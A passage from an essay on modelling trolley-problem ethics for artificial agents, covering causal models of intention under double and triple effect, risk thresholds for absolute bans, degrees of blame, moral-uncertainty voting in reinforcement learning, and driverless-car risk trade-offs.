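If the model has separate variables for the hit and the death, the agent intends to stop the trolley and intends it to hit the man. The agent does not intend the man's death, because if the man were about to die of something else, somebody would still have to stop the trolley. If the model merges the hit and the death into one variable, the agent does intend the death.

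The causal test for means divides the models in the same way. Suppose the agent has pulled the lever and the program makes *D* false. In the model with a separate variable for the hit, *TH* is still true and the trolley still stops, so the death is not a means to the rescue. The hit is a means, but the fourth clause of double effect rules out only bad means, and the hit has no utility of its own, so the clause holds. In the merged model, the trolley continues into the five when *D* is false, so the death is a means and the clause fails. Double effect therefore permits pulling the lever in the model with *TH* and forbids it in the merged model.

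Adding a variable can also create an intention. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, studying costs a student 1, good grades are worth 10 to her, and they lead to a job worth another 10, so studying scores 19. If the grades were certain, the job would follow and she would score 20 without studying, so she intends to get the grades. If only the job were certain, she would score 10 without studying, so she would still study. By the definition, she therefore does not intend to get the job, although she wants it as much as the grades. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner repair this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. If the 10 for grades comes from that feeling, she would stop studying only if both the feeling and the job were certain, so she now intends to get the job too.

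### Thomson's objection and the split footbridge

Thomson objects to the view that the push is wrong because it uses a person, and her objection also threatens double effect. If the death is a means in both the loop and footbridge cases, the principle has to forbid both acts, but Thomson thought the agent in the loop case may turn the trolley. The model with a separate variable for the hit looks like a good reply, because it lets a defender of double effect agree with her about the loop.

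The trouble is that the same reply works on the footbridge. Let *h* be true if the trolley hits the man whom the agent pushes:

*h* := *a*₁

*c*₁ := *h*

*c*₂ := ¬*h*

If the program makes *c*₁ false after the push, the trolley still hits the man and stops, and the five still live, so his death is no longer a means of saving them. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, the agent intends the hit but not the death. With HERA's survival values, the fifth clause gives −1 + 5 = 4. All five clauses hold, so double effect permits the push.

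These equations are the same as those of the loop with a separate hit, apart from the names of the variables. The loop and the footbridge also have matching equations when the hit and the death are merged into one variable in both. A program that has only equations and utilities must therefore treat the two cases alike, provided the modeller describes them in the same detail. To get Thomson's verdicts, the modeller would have to separate the hit from the death in the loop and merge them in the footbridge, although the trolley is just as deadly in both cases.

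She could instead give the hit a negative utility. The fourth clause has no threshold, so any negative number will make it forbid the push. The number doesn't change the verdict in the switch case, because the five survive whether or not the trolley hits the workman. This restores the common verdicts on the switch and the footbridge, and forbids turning the trolley at the loop. It would also forbid pushing a man in armour who stops the trolley and walks away unhurt. Thomson, who objected to the toppling itself, might accept that, but someone who objects only to killing would not.

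*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) describes a footbridge scenario in which the push "will damage the trolley and stop it; it will also kill" the man. Read literally, that wording makes the stopping and the death two separate effects of the push. The paper still concludes that double effect forbids the push, because the agent uses the man as a means. But a clause about bad consequences covers only using the man's death, not using the man himself.

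### How near is too near

Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, the question of how close a harm must be to what someone intends before it counts as intended. *Niebezpieczne związki* (Chyrowicz 2023) traces the problem to Foot's 1967 paper, which contains the story of the potholers and their dynamite. Another standard example is Jonathan Bennett's bomber, who bombs a city only to make its civilians look dead. *The Closeness Problem* (Stuchlik 2021) presents the objection to double effect that intentions are so fine-grained that an agent hardly ever has to intend harm, so the doctrine fails to rule out conduct that it should. In a causal model, the bomber's excuse depends on having separate variables for looking dead and being dead.

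One strategy, which Pruss (2020) calls broadening intentions, is to count a person as intending a harm if he intends something close enough to it. A modeller can do this by merging the variables, or by keeping them apart and adding a rule that extends the intention from the hit to the death. Both methods need a criterion of closeness, and Stuchlik reports that one is extremely difficult to specify. Suppose the rule is to merge two events whenever one always follows the other. The hit then merges with the death, and double effect forbids the push. But in the switch case the workman's death always follows the throwing of the switch, so the rule merges those events too. The act itself becomes a killing, with a utility of −1, and the first clause forbids the bystander to throw the switch. Restricting the rule to neighbouring events doesn't help, because *c*₁ := *a*₁ makes the throw and the death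 neighbours.

Warren Quinn, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, answers by objecting to what he calls direct agency rather than to intended harm. In direct agency, harm comes to people because the agent deliberately involves them in something that serves his purpose. The harm itself need not be useful, or close to anything useful. To model this, a modeller represents the hit separately from the harm and records whom it involves. The program then checks for an event that involves a person, is a means to the agent's goal, and harms that person. The hit on the footbridge meets all three conditions. The hit in the switch case does not, because it isn't a means, and neither does the collision with the man in armour, because it doesn't harm him.

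Under Quinn's rule, turning the trolley at the loop is direct agency, although he would not necessarily forbid it, since he requires only a larger benefit to offset the harm. The rule also classifies as direct agency some cases that defenders of double effect have used as examples of permissible side effects. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade uses his own body to shield his comrades, so his death comes about through direct agency. If his act is still permissible, something other than the distinction between means and side effects has to explain why.

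Pruss gives a different account of the wrong in *Two looping trolley scenarios* (2023). He accepts that an agent who puts a man in front of a trolley may intend only that his body absorb its kinetic energy, but argues that exposing someone to lethal danger in this way can be wrong even if it is not intentional killing. Whether it is wrong depends partly on consent and on authority over the person, so it may be permissible to push a willing hero onto a grenade if he cannot jump. The modeller would need a variable for consent as well as one for the hit, and would give the hit a negative utility only when consent is absent.

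All of these proposals can forbid the push, but each needs a standard of closeness, a rule against involving people, or a wrong of endangerment, none of which the physical description of the case supplies. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* surveys the versions of the objection and concludes that the strongest, a dilemma built from two of them, remains unsolved.

### Acting because of a harm

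Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, agrees with Thomson that the agent in the loop case needs the trolley to hit the man, but denies that the agent has to turn it in order to make it hit him. The agent may turn the trolley to keep it from killing the five in its original direction, and do so because, or on condition that, the man will stop it from looping back to them. Kamm calls the principle that permits this the doctrine of triple effect, because it distinguishes effects we intend, effects we merely foresee, and effects because of which we act.

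Kamm illustrates the distinction with the example of a party, which Liao (2008) retells in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*. A host wants to have fun but would not hold the party if she had to clean up alone. She expects her friends to feel indebted and help. She gives the party because they will feel that way, but not in order to make them feel it. A common test for intention counts an effect as intended if the agent would not act without it resulting from the act. Kamm concludes that this test is wrong, since the host would not give the party unless her friends would feel indebted, yet she does not intend them to feel that way.

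Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test asks about the opposite situation, in which the effect will happen whatever the agent does. It can reproduce Kamm's view of the loop if each threat to the five has its own variable, though neither she nor they build such a model. Let *F* be 1 if the trolley hits the five from the front and *B* be 1 if it hits them from behind, with the hit and the man's death merged as *D*:

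*D* = *A*

*F* = 1 − *A*

*B* = *A* × (1 − *D*)

Kamm compares the loop with a case in which a deadly tractor is also heading for the five. There is no loop, but if the agent turns the trolley it will hit a man, and the collision will stop the tractor. She suggests that turning the trolley may be permissible at the loop and impermissible here. The tractor threatens the five independently of anything the agent does, whereas the threat from behind exists only because he turned the trolley. In equations, the tractor kills the five unless *D* is 1, and *B* drops out. Turning the trolley scores −1 in both cases, and doing nothing scores as follows:

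| What the modeller fixes | Loop | Tractor |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | −5 | −5 |
| the man dies | −6 | −6 |
| the trolley does not hit the five from the front | 0 | −5 |
| both | −1 | −1 |

In the loop case, the agent would leave the lever alone if the five were safe from the front, so he does not intend the death. In the tractor case, he would leave it alone only if the five were safe from the front and the man were already dead, so he does intend the death. On the footbridge, where *F* = 1 − *D*, fixing the death is enough by itself to keep him from acting, so he intends it there too. These answers match Kamm's verdicts on all three cases.

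The fourth clause of double effect still forbids turning the trolley at the loop. If the program makes *D* false after the agent pulls the lever, *B* becomes 1 and the five die, so the death is a means, though the agent does not intend it. A programmer who wanted triple effect would have to delete the fourth clause and rely on the second. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* describes triple effect as allowing harm as a means if the agent does not explicitly intend it.

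The match with Kamm depends on how the model treats a case that cannot happen on these tracks. To fix the man's death while the agent does nothing, the modeller has to suppose that a trolley hits him although nobody has pulled the lever. The equation *F* = 1 − *A* then sends the runaway trolley into the five as well, as if a second trolley had hit the man. If the same trolley hits him, it stops there, and the equation should be *F* = (1 − *A*) × (1 − *D*). With this equation, fixing the death gives −1, and the agent intends the death. The two equations give the same results whether the agent pulls the lever or leaves it alone, so the modeller could not choose between them by observing the actual tracks.

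Kamm's critics object to separating the front from the back. Liao argues that the agent has the same reason to protect the five from both directions, so he aims simply to keep the trolley from hitting them. Pruss makes the same objection and adds that, with the man on the track, there was never any danger from behind. Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, argues that turning the trolley does not lessen the threat to the five if we set aside the man's stopping it. A modeller who agreed could use one variable for whether the five die. This variable would be 1 − *A* × *D* in both the loop and tractor cases, since the five live only if the agent turns the trolley and it hits the man. Under the test, the agent then intends the man's death in neither case, so Kamm's contrast between them disappears.

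Kamm also treats what the agent would be willing to do as evidence of his intention. Suppose the turned trolley would jump over the man unless the agent gave it an extra push. She thinks the agent need not be committed to giving that push, which suggests that he was not aiming at the hit. Liao replies with a case in which a guest's mortal enemy asks him to pass the nuts. The guest notices that the tray contains nuts to which his enemy is fatally allergic, and passes it. Liao says the guest intends to kill, even if he would try nothing else should his enemy not eat the nuts.

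If the agent does give the extra push, Kamm holds that he acts in order to hit the man. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test gives the same result only if the reference set includes turning the trolley without the push, because the hit is exactly what the push adds to that option. If the only alternative in the set is doing nothing, the agent's whole aim under the test is still to protect the five from being hit from the front.

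### Whether the five shield the one

In Thomson's version of the loop, the five shield the man on the side track, so if they were absent, a trolley that went straight would kill him. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, he is safe if the trolley goes straight. The usual models omit this difference. Representing it requires a variable *N* that is 1 if the five are on the main track, in addition to *A*, which is 1 if the agent diverts the trolley, and *D*, which is 1 if the man dies. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, *D* = *A* whatever the value of *N*. In Thomson's, *D* = 1 if *A* = 1 or *N* = 0. Both equations reduce to *D* = *A* when *N* = 1, so a model that assumes the five are present can't distinguish the two versions.

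Pruss suggests that this difference may decide the case. He imagines a trolley entering a narrow tunnel in which five small people stand in front of a large one. All six are in its path, and he thinks it permissible to move the large person to the front, because nobody should be protected by the deaths of five others. Turning the trolley in Thomson's layout likewise changes the order in which it reaches six people who are already in danger. If the trolley would otherwise have missed the man, turning it is more like grabbing a bystander and pushing him onto the track.

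According to Otsuka, Michael Costa argued in 1987 that the shielding partly explains why turning the trolley is permissible. Otsuka recommends removing the shielding from the case, so that the loop tests only the use of a person as a means. Whether *N* belongs in the model is therefore a moral question, because it depends on whether being shielded by others weakens a person's claim not to be hit.

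### How people judge the loop

Otsuka reports that most moral philosophers who have expressed a view share Thomson's judgement about the loop. Members of the public who took the psychologist Marc Hauser's online Moral Sense Test were more divided. About 90% said that turning the trolley in the switch case was permissible, and about 90% rejected pushing someone off the footbridge, but they split roughly equally over a case modelled on the loop.

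Support for acting at the loop was higher in the survey by Awad and colleagues, but it again fell between support for acting in the switch and footbridge cases. They also review Many Labs 2, an earlier project covering 19 countries. Its participants significantly preferred acting at the switch to acting at the loop in 11 countries, and acting at the loop to pushing in 16. In Awad and colleagues' own data, the gap between the switch and the loop is fairly uniform across countries with large samples, while the gap between the loop and the footbridge varies more. They infer that the shared order reflects basic cognitive processes, but *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* says they offer no evidence for this.

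Double effect cannot reproduce this middle position with either of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's models. It permits turning the trolley, as in the switch case, when the hit has a separate variable, and forbids it, as in the footbridge case, when the variable is merged. The averages could come from a mix of people who describe the case in different ways, but participants were not asked how they understood the man's role.

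The order in which people read the stories also matters. *Putting the Trolley in Order* (2011) found that judgements about the loop vary with the context in which people consider it. According to *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, participants rated turning the trolley less permissible if they had just read a push case than if they had just read the switch case. Perhaps people see the man on the loop as an obstacle after the push case and as an unlucky workman after the switch case. Whatever the explanation, this variation makes an immediate reaction to the loop a weak basis for rejecting double effect. Thomson's argument also rests on her claim that an extra bit of track cannot matter much, and the experiments do not bear on that claim.

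### Rules for choosing variables

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest merging the hit and the death if the agent "cannot even imagine" one without the other. This makes intention depend on what the agent can imagine. Two people could push the same man for the same reason, and only the one who could not imagine him surviving would intend to kill him. The rule is even less useful to someone designing a program, since what the program can "imagine" depends on the variables she gives it.

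A more objective rule would give two events separate variables whenever some possible intervention changes one and not the other. Armour, or a surgeon waiting beside the track, could keep the man alive after the trolley hits him. The trolley would still stop, so the merged equation *TS* = *D* would give the wrong result, and the hit needs its own variable. Sarmiento and colleagues advise modelling the lever's effect on the trolley first, which also favours a separate variable for the hit. Halpern and Hitchcock's ban on logically related variables allows this, because a collision does not logically entail a death.

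An engineer could apply the intervention rule without any view about who may kill whom. Of the two loop models, it would select the one with a separate variable for the hit. But it would also require a separate variable for the hit in the footbridge case, and double effect would then permit the push unless she gave the hit a negative utility or adopted something like Quinn's rule. She would then be making the moral judgement when she set the utilities or chose the principle, rather than when she chose the variables.

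Ordinary descriptions of what an agent intended are no more neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. A person who says that this agent intended the workman's death, but that the bystander who saves five people merely foresees it, is letting disapproval affect the description. The equations have the same form in both cases. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, an agent who values the flower at 2 and the workman at 1 intends only to save the flower, since he would leave the trolley alone if the flower were safe. His act is wrong because of the value he puts on the workman's life. A modeller who rewrote the equations to make the death count as intended would be treating her disapproval as a fact about causes.

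## Uncertain outcomes and uncertain values

Trolley problems specify the outcome of each option, and most models of them do too. In reality, pushing a man off a footbridge might not stop the trolley, because he could land beside the rails or be too light. An agent can also be unsure how much a death matters, or which moral principle is right.

### A push that might fail

Suppose the push stops the trolley with probability *p*. The man dies whether or not it works, and the five die if it fails, so the expected number of deaths is

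1 + 5(1 − *p*)

If the agent refrains, five people die for certain. Pushing therefore saves lives on average only if *p* is above 0.2, or above 1/*n* if there are *n* people on the track.

If the switch works with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the trolley on its course, the expected number of deaths from trying it is *q* + 5(1 − *q*), which is below 5 for any *q* above 0. A failed switch adds no deaths, whereas a failed push from the footbridge kills one person without saving the five. So even a plain utilitarian can treat the two cases differently when outcomes are uncertain. Some people who reject the push in surveys may do so because they doubt it would work.

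The doctrine of double effect forbids pushing the man whatever the value of *p*, because his death would either be a means to the rescue or save nobody.

The principle is harder to apply to a push that might not kill. Suppose the man wears armour, so that his body is sure to stop the trolley but he dies only with probability *r*. Suppose also that the modeller counts his death, if it happens, as a means. If the penalty for such a death is 10, as in the earlier example, pushing has an expected utility of −11*r* and refraining has −5, so the agent should push if *r* is below 5/11, or about 0.45. This calculation doesn't work for an absolute ban, which sets no finite penalty to multiply by *r*.

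### A ban on killing and a risk of killing

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) describes three ways to extend an absolute ban to risky acts. The ban might apply at any probability above zero, but nearly everything people do, including driving a friend to the airport, carries some risk of killing an innocent person. It might apply only at certainty, but hardly anything is certain, so it would almost never apply. Or it might apply above some threshold probability *t*.

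In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) argue against the threshold with a case of two skiers. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier responsible. The agent may kill a deliberate attacker but must never kill an innocent skier, meaning one who is merely careless. Each skier has an independent probability *p* of being innocent, so the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 2*p* − *p*². If *p* is 0.08, that chance is about 0.15. With a threshold *t* of 0.1, *p* is below the threshold but the combined chance is above it, so the agent may shoot either skier but not both.

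Someone could answer that the threshold applies to each shot separately. Jackson and Smith then suppose that the agent can hit both skiers with one bullet. That single act carries a risk of 0.15, and it would be odd to forbid it while permitting the same two killings with two bullets.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, reply that the threshold should apply to each person, not to each act. They base the ban on what an individual is entitled to object to. Neither skier faces more than a 0.08 chance of a wrongful death, so neither has a valid complaint under the threshold, and the agent may shoot both, however many bullets he uses.

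Huemer objects that this rule favours spreading a risk over many people. In his example, a soldier can end a war either by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by letting a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroying it with a nuclear missile. Each city has a million innocent inhabitants, who each face a 10% risk. If the limit is 10% per person, the rule forbids the shot and permits the missile. The original problem also returns when two separate acts endanger the same person. I think the missile case refutes the rule as it stands. A defender could add a second limit on the expected number of victims, but that would bring back the aggregation that the reply was meant to avoid.

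Huemer argues that uncertainty is a problem for double effect too, even though agents can know their own intentions when they can't know the results. The principle still has to cover a person who intentionally harms somebody who may or may not be innocent. A pilot who bombs a city to frighten its government could say that he didn't care whether the inhabitants were innocent, and that his plan would have worked just as well if they had all been soldiers. Nobody would accept this defence, so the principle needs a probability of innocence above which the bombing is wrong.

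Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018), tries to show that the threshold need not be arbitrary. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose someone may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather watch a game. If keeping a promise is more choiceworthy than anything done for ordinary reasons, and breaking one is less choiceworthy, then painting dominates the game exactly when the probability that the promise was made is at least 0.5. Tarsney admits that 0.5 is lenient for graver matters, since a judge should not punish a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. He presents it as a minimum that stricter principles could add to.

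Tarsney also describes a chain of cases that is a problem for anyone who holds an absolute ban. Most people would let an agent run a 1% risk of killing one innocent person to save ten. A thousand agents could then each do so independently, although at least one innocent death would be almost certain. If that is allowed, it is hard to see why one agent may not take all thousand risks, or take them with one button, or press the button when exactly ten of the thousand targets are certain to be innocent. In that last case, pressing the button is certain to kill ten innocent people to save ten thousand. Tarsney thinks the least bad place to break the chain is between making a thousand choices with one button and making a single choice. A programmer who installs one rule in a thousand robots makes a single choice, so her choice would be forbidden even if each robot's act looked acceptable.

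A finite utility function can imitate an absolute ban on killing and still tolerate small risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example in which the value of saving any number of lives never rises above 100, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. No rescue can justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough rescue can justify up to a 10% risk of doing so. If saving five people is worth 5 on this scale, the agent may push the man in armour only if *r* is below 0.005. That threshold depends on the cap and the penalty the modeller chooses. The cap also means that, once the value of a rescue is close to 100, saving a thousand more lives adds almost nothing.

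### Degrees of blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use probabilities to measure how far an agent is to blame for an outcome. Take an act *a*, an alternative *a*′ and a bad outcome *φ*. The first ingredient is how much likelier the act made the outcome:

*δ* = max(0, P(*φ* if *a*) − P(*φ* if *a*′))

The second is how costly the alternative would have been for the agent. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, *δ* for Tom's death is 1, but few people would blame Bob. With *c*(*a*) as the expected cost of an act, the degree of blameworthiness relative to *a*′ is

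*δ* × (*N* − max(*c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*

and the agent's overall degree is the highest figure for any alternative. *N* is a number larger than the cost of any available act. When *N* is very large the cost hardly matters, and when it is only just above the cost of saving Tom, Bob's blame is close to 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the size of the reduction as somewhat subjective.

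Their lever example shows why blame is assigned for particular outcomes. Six people will die if the agent does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five will die anyway, but the sixth person's chance of death falls from 1 to 0.2. If he does not pull, he bears no blame for the five deaths, because he could not have prevented them. His blame for the sixth death is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 before costs. If pulling has a cost of 3 and *N* is 10, his blame falls to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and if *N* is 4, it falls to 0.2.

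In the plain switch case, the measure doesn't tell the agent what to do. Ignoring costs, the degrees are as follows:

| Outcome | Blame for pulling the lever | Blame for not pulling it |
|---|---|---|
| The workman dies | 1 | 0 |
| The five die | 0 | 1 |
| Somebody dies | 0 | 0 |
| At least two people die | 0 | 1 |

Either choice makes the agent fully blameworthy for some death. The last two rows show that the degree of blame also depends on which outcome the modeller asks about. Pushing the man off the footbridge gives the same degrees as pulling the lever, because the measure takes no account of means. If the push works only with probability *p*, the blame for refraining falls to *p*, while the blame for killing the man stays at 1.

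A cost to pulling the lever makes inaction less blameworthy. If pulling costs the agent 3 and *N* is 10, his blame for letting the five die is 0.7, but his blame for killing the workman is still 1, because not pulling has no cost. A program that minimised its highest degree of blame would therefore not pull the lever. Adding up the blame for each victim reverses the result, with 3.5 for refraining and 1 for pulling, but this assumes, with Parfit and against Taurek, that the number of victims matters.

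Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blameworthiness as one part of moral responsibility, along with causation and intention, and do not offer the measure as a complete guide to action. The agent who pulls the lever is fully blameworthy for a death he does not intend. Conversely, an assassin who poisons a drink causes and intends the death, but his degree of blame is 0 if a backup would certainly have poisoned the drink otherwise. If the backup had only a 90% chance of acting, the assassin's degree of blame is 0.1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a degree of 0 in a similar story, and point out that in real life nobody can be certain the backup would act.

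Blame is harder to assign in groups. Suppose ten people stand at the switch, and each thinks that each of the others has an even chance of throwing it. If one of them holds back, the five die only if the other nine also hold back, which has a probability of about 0.002. His degree of blame is therefore about 0.002, even if nobody throws the switch and the five die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same pattern among fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. They suggest treating the group as a single agent, whose blame would be close to 1, but leave open how to divide it among the members.

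The result also depends on whose probabilities the modeller uses. A drunk driver may sincerely think an accident is unlikely, and a doctor may not have read the warning about a drug. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities that the doctor should have had. A bystander who throws the switch without checking the side track may put the chance of hitting anybody at 1%. His blame for the workman's death is 0.01 on his own estimate and 1 on the estimate he would have made if he had looked. To choose between the two estimates, the modeller has to decide how carefully a bystander ought to look.

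### Probabilities over values

In all these calculations the agent knows the utilities and is unsure only about the facts. Lindner and colleagues reverse this in an extension of HERA, giving the robot several causal agency models with different utilities and a probability for each.

They illustrate it with a problem known as cake or death, which they take from Stuart Armstrong. A robot can bake people a cake or kill three people, and does not know which of these is good. A cake is worth +1 or −1 and the three deaths are worth +3 or −3, which gives four models, each with a starting probability of 0.25. The robot learns by watching people praise or condemn things. It assumes that people praise something with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is not, and that they condemn bad things in the same proportions. First it sees somebody praise a cake, and then it sees somebody condemn a death:

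| | Both bad | Only cake good | Only deaths good | Both good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After praise for a cake | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| After condemnation of a death | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The robot's "belief in permissibility" of an act is the total probability of the models in which a given principle permits that act. The utilitarian principle permits baking in the first two models, where the deaths are bad, and killing in the other two. The three principles give these figures at each stage:

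| Principle | Belief that baking is permissible | Belief that killing is permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.50, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.20 |
| Double effect | 0.50, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.20 |
| Pareto | 0.75, 0.90, 0.96 | 0.75, 0.60, 0.36 |

Praise for baking a cake does not change the utilitarian figures, because baking could still be wrong if killing were the better option. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing whether human utilitarians also find such praise uninformative.

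The same method can handle uncertainty about the value of survival, which is fixed within any single model. Suppose a robot at the switch assigns probability 0.7 to a model in which survival is as good as death is bad, and 0.3 to a model in which survival has no value. Double effect permits throwing the switch only in the first model, so the robot's degree of belief that throwing it is permissible is 0.7. Under the utilitarian principle it is 1, because throwing the switch has the highest utility in both models.

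A high belief in permissibility is not by itself a reason to act, because Lindner and colleagues define it as a measure of how sure the robot is, and it ignores how bad a mistake would be. After the praise for the cake, the utilitarian belief in permissibility is the same for baking and killing, yet baking has an expected utility of 0.6 and killing has 0. A robot that acted on the highest belief in permissibility would be following a rule discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which is to pick whichever option is most likely to be permissible. The encyclopedia objects that an agent following this rule would accept a 49% chance of an atrocity to avoid a 51% chance of a trivial wrong.

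### Theories that vote

HERA assigns probabilities to utilities but keeps the moral principle fixed. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, let an agent divide its credence, or degree of belief, among moral theories. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards through trial and error, to train agents on small trolley problems set on grids. The trolley moves one square to the right at each step. If the agent is standing on the switch square when the trolley reaches the fork, the trolley turns and hits one bystander. Otherwise it hits *X* people.

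Each theory scores every outcome. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, so diverting the trolley scores −1 and doing nothing scores −*X*. The deontological theory counts only the harm that the agent causes, so the scores are −1 and 0. The obvious method is to multiply each theory's scores by the agent's credence in that theory and add the results. With equal credences and five people on the track (*X* = 5), diverting wins by 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. But if the modeller had written the deontological theory's −1 as −10, which leaves all its preferences the same, doing nothing would win by 3. Neither theory determines how its scores should be scaled relative to the other's.

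Ecoffet and Lehman therefore have the agent choose actions by a vote among moral theories, weighted by its credence in each. In their first system, Nash voting, each theory receives an equal budget, which it divides among votes for or against actions. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted total. Training adjusts each theory's voting strategy to get the best results for that theory against the others' strategies.

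In the basic trolley problem, the result of Nash voting did not depend on *X*, the number of people on the track. Each theory used its whole voting budget on its preferred action, so the theory with more credence won. When each episode contained two trolley problems, with a new and unknown *X* in the second, the theories had a reason to save votes for higher stakes, and the first *X* began to affect the first decision.

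The second system, variance voting, doesn't allow such tactics. It turns each theory's actual preferences into votes by subtracting the theory's average score for the available actions and dividing by a measure of how widely its scores usually vary:

vote = (*Q* − *μ*) / *σ*

*Q* is the expected total score under the theory if the agent takes this action now and then acts as usual, *μ* is the average of *Q* over the actions, and *σ*² is the variance of *Q* across actions, averaged over the situations the agent meets. Under this system, the credence required for utilitarianism to determine the agent's choice fell as *X* grew.

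In a simplified version with only one decision, suppose *X* is 2 in half of the agent's trolley problems and 8 in the other half. For utilitarianism, *σ* is then 2.5, and its vote for diverting the trolley is 0.2 when *X* is 2 and 1.4 when *X* is 8. The deontological theory always votes −1. The agent therefore diverts the trolley from two people only if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.83, and from eight people only if it is above 0.42. If *X* were always 8, *σ* would be 3.5, the vote would be 1, and the required credence would rise to 0.5. Whoever chooses the training problems therefore influences how strongly utilitarianism votes to save eight people.

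Variance voting can also find a compromise. In another grid, the agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley onto two people, or do nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman set the deontological penalty for the push at 4, citing double effect, so the distinction between means and side effects enters the model as a number. If *X* is always 5, the votes are:

| | Push the man | Divert onto two | Do nothing |
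|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Utilitarian vote | 0.98 | 0.39 | −1.37 |
| Deontological vote | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Total at equal credences | −0.20 | 0.39 | −0.20 |

On these figures, diverting the trolley wins whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 0.25 and 0.75, although neither theory ranks it first. Nash voting almost never selected it, except in some runs where the theories were trained without information about which opponent they faced.

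Variance voting can be swayed by an option that neither theory would ever choose. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, which scores −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for the deontological theory, the agent did nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. With *X* always 8, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley rose from 0.5 to about 0.82. The doomsday action widens the range of utilitarian scores so much that the difference between one death and eight becomes small by comparison. Nash voting did not have this problem. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that some such fault is unavoidable, since no fixed voting rule can always respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless one voter dictates the result.

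The designer also has to supply the credences, from her own beliefs or from a survey. Ecoffet and Lehman's agents can switch to new credences without retraining, but they don't learn them. *Accounting for Context* (2026) addresses how to shape moral credences for value alignment, the task of making AI systems act on human values.

### What a car decides

The best-known objection to using trolley cases for machines, which comes from the ethics of driverless cars, is that the cases specify who will die more exactly than any car will be able to predict. The Moral Machine, an online survey with about 2.3 million users, asked people to imagine a car whose brakes fail. Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of "trolley problem"* (2018) describes one scenario in which the car can either go straight on and kill three elderly pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill its three passengers.

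*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises Nyholm and Smids's 2016 argument that real driving differs from the trolley problem. Its outcomes are uncertain, its decisions unfold continuously rather than as one sudden choice between two options, and the task is to manage risks rather than distribute certain harms. Patrick Lin argued in the same year that routine design choices matter more than rare dilemmas. How hard a car brakes and how it passes cyclists affect the risks of everyone on the road.

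Iyad Rahwan, one of the Moral Machine's creators, told Prospect that the trolley problem is "an abstraction to capture the presence of trade-offs" and that critics who dismiss the dilemmas as rare miss the point. For example, a car's position in its lane can shift risk between cyclists, passengers and pedestrians.

To test this reply, suppose that keeping further from a cyclist cuts the cyclist's chance of dying from 5 in a million to zero, but raises an oncoming driver's from zero to 1 in a million. The expected utilities are those of the switch case divided by a million, so the utilitarian ranking is the same. A manufacturer whose cars pass cyclists a million times can expect one death if the cars keep further away and five if they don't, so a utilitarian should agree with Rahwan.

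Other principles do not extend as well to small risks. A threshold ban that forbids an act certain to kill will usually permit one with a one-in-a-million risk of death, so it allows both settings. The clause against harmful means rules out neither setting, because neither person's death would help the other. The reply therefore defends the switch case as a model of driving better than it defends the footbridge case. It also does not answer the objection about time, since a car can slow down, gather more data and change course, whereas the bystander acts once.

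Recent engineering papers largely accept the objection and model the trade-off as a distribution of risk. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) uses the example of a car approaching a crosswalk with poor visibility, where slowing down protects pedestrians but holds up traffic. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) associates the trolley problem with the early debate and argues that cars should also anticipate ethical concerns in everyday traffic, before a crisis develops. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) weighs the benefits and drawbacks of a manoeuvre for all road users. Cutting in front of a slower car may be objectively safe, but the people in that car may still feel endangered.

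The older disputes about principles remain when agents work with risks. The 2025 reinforcement learning paper describes an earlier planner that ranks road users by priority and reduces their collision risks in that order. If pedestrians come first and the planner follows the ranking strictly, it will accept any increase in the passengers' risk to reduce a pedestrian's risk even slightly. Huemer found the same difficulty in a ban that applies at any probability above zero.

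## Where an artificial agent gets its equations and utilities

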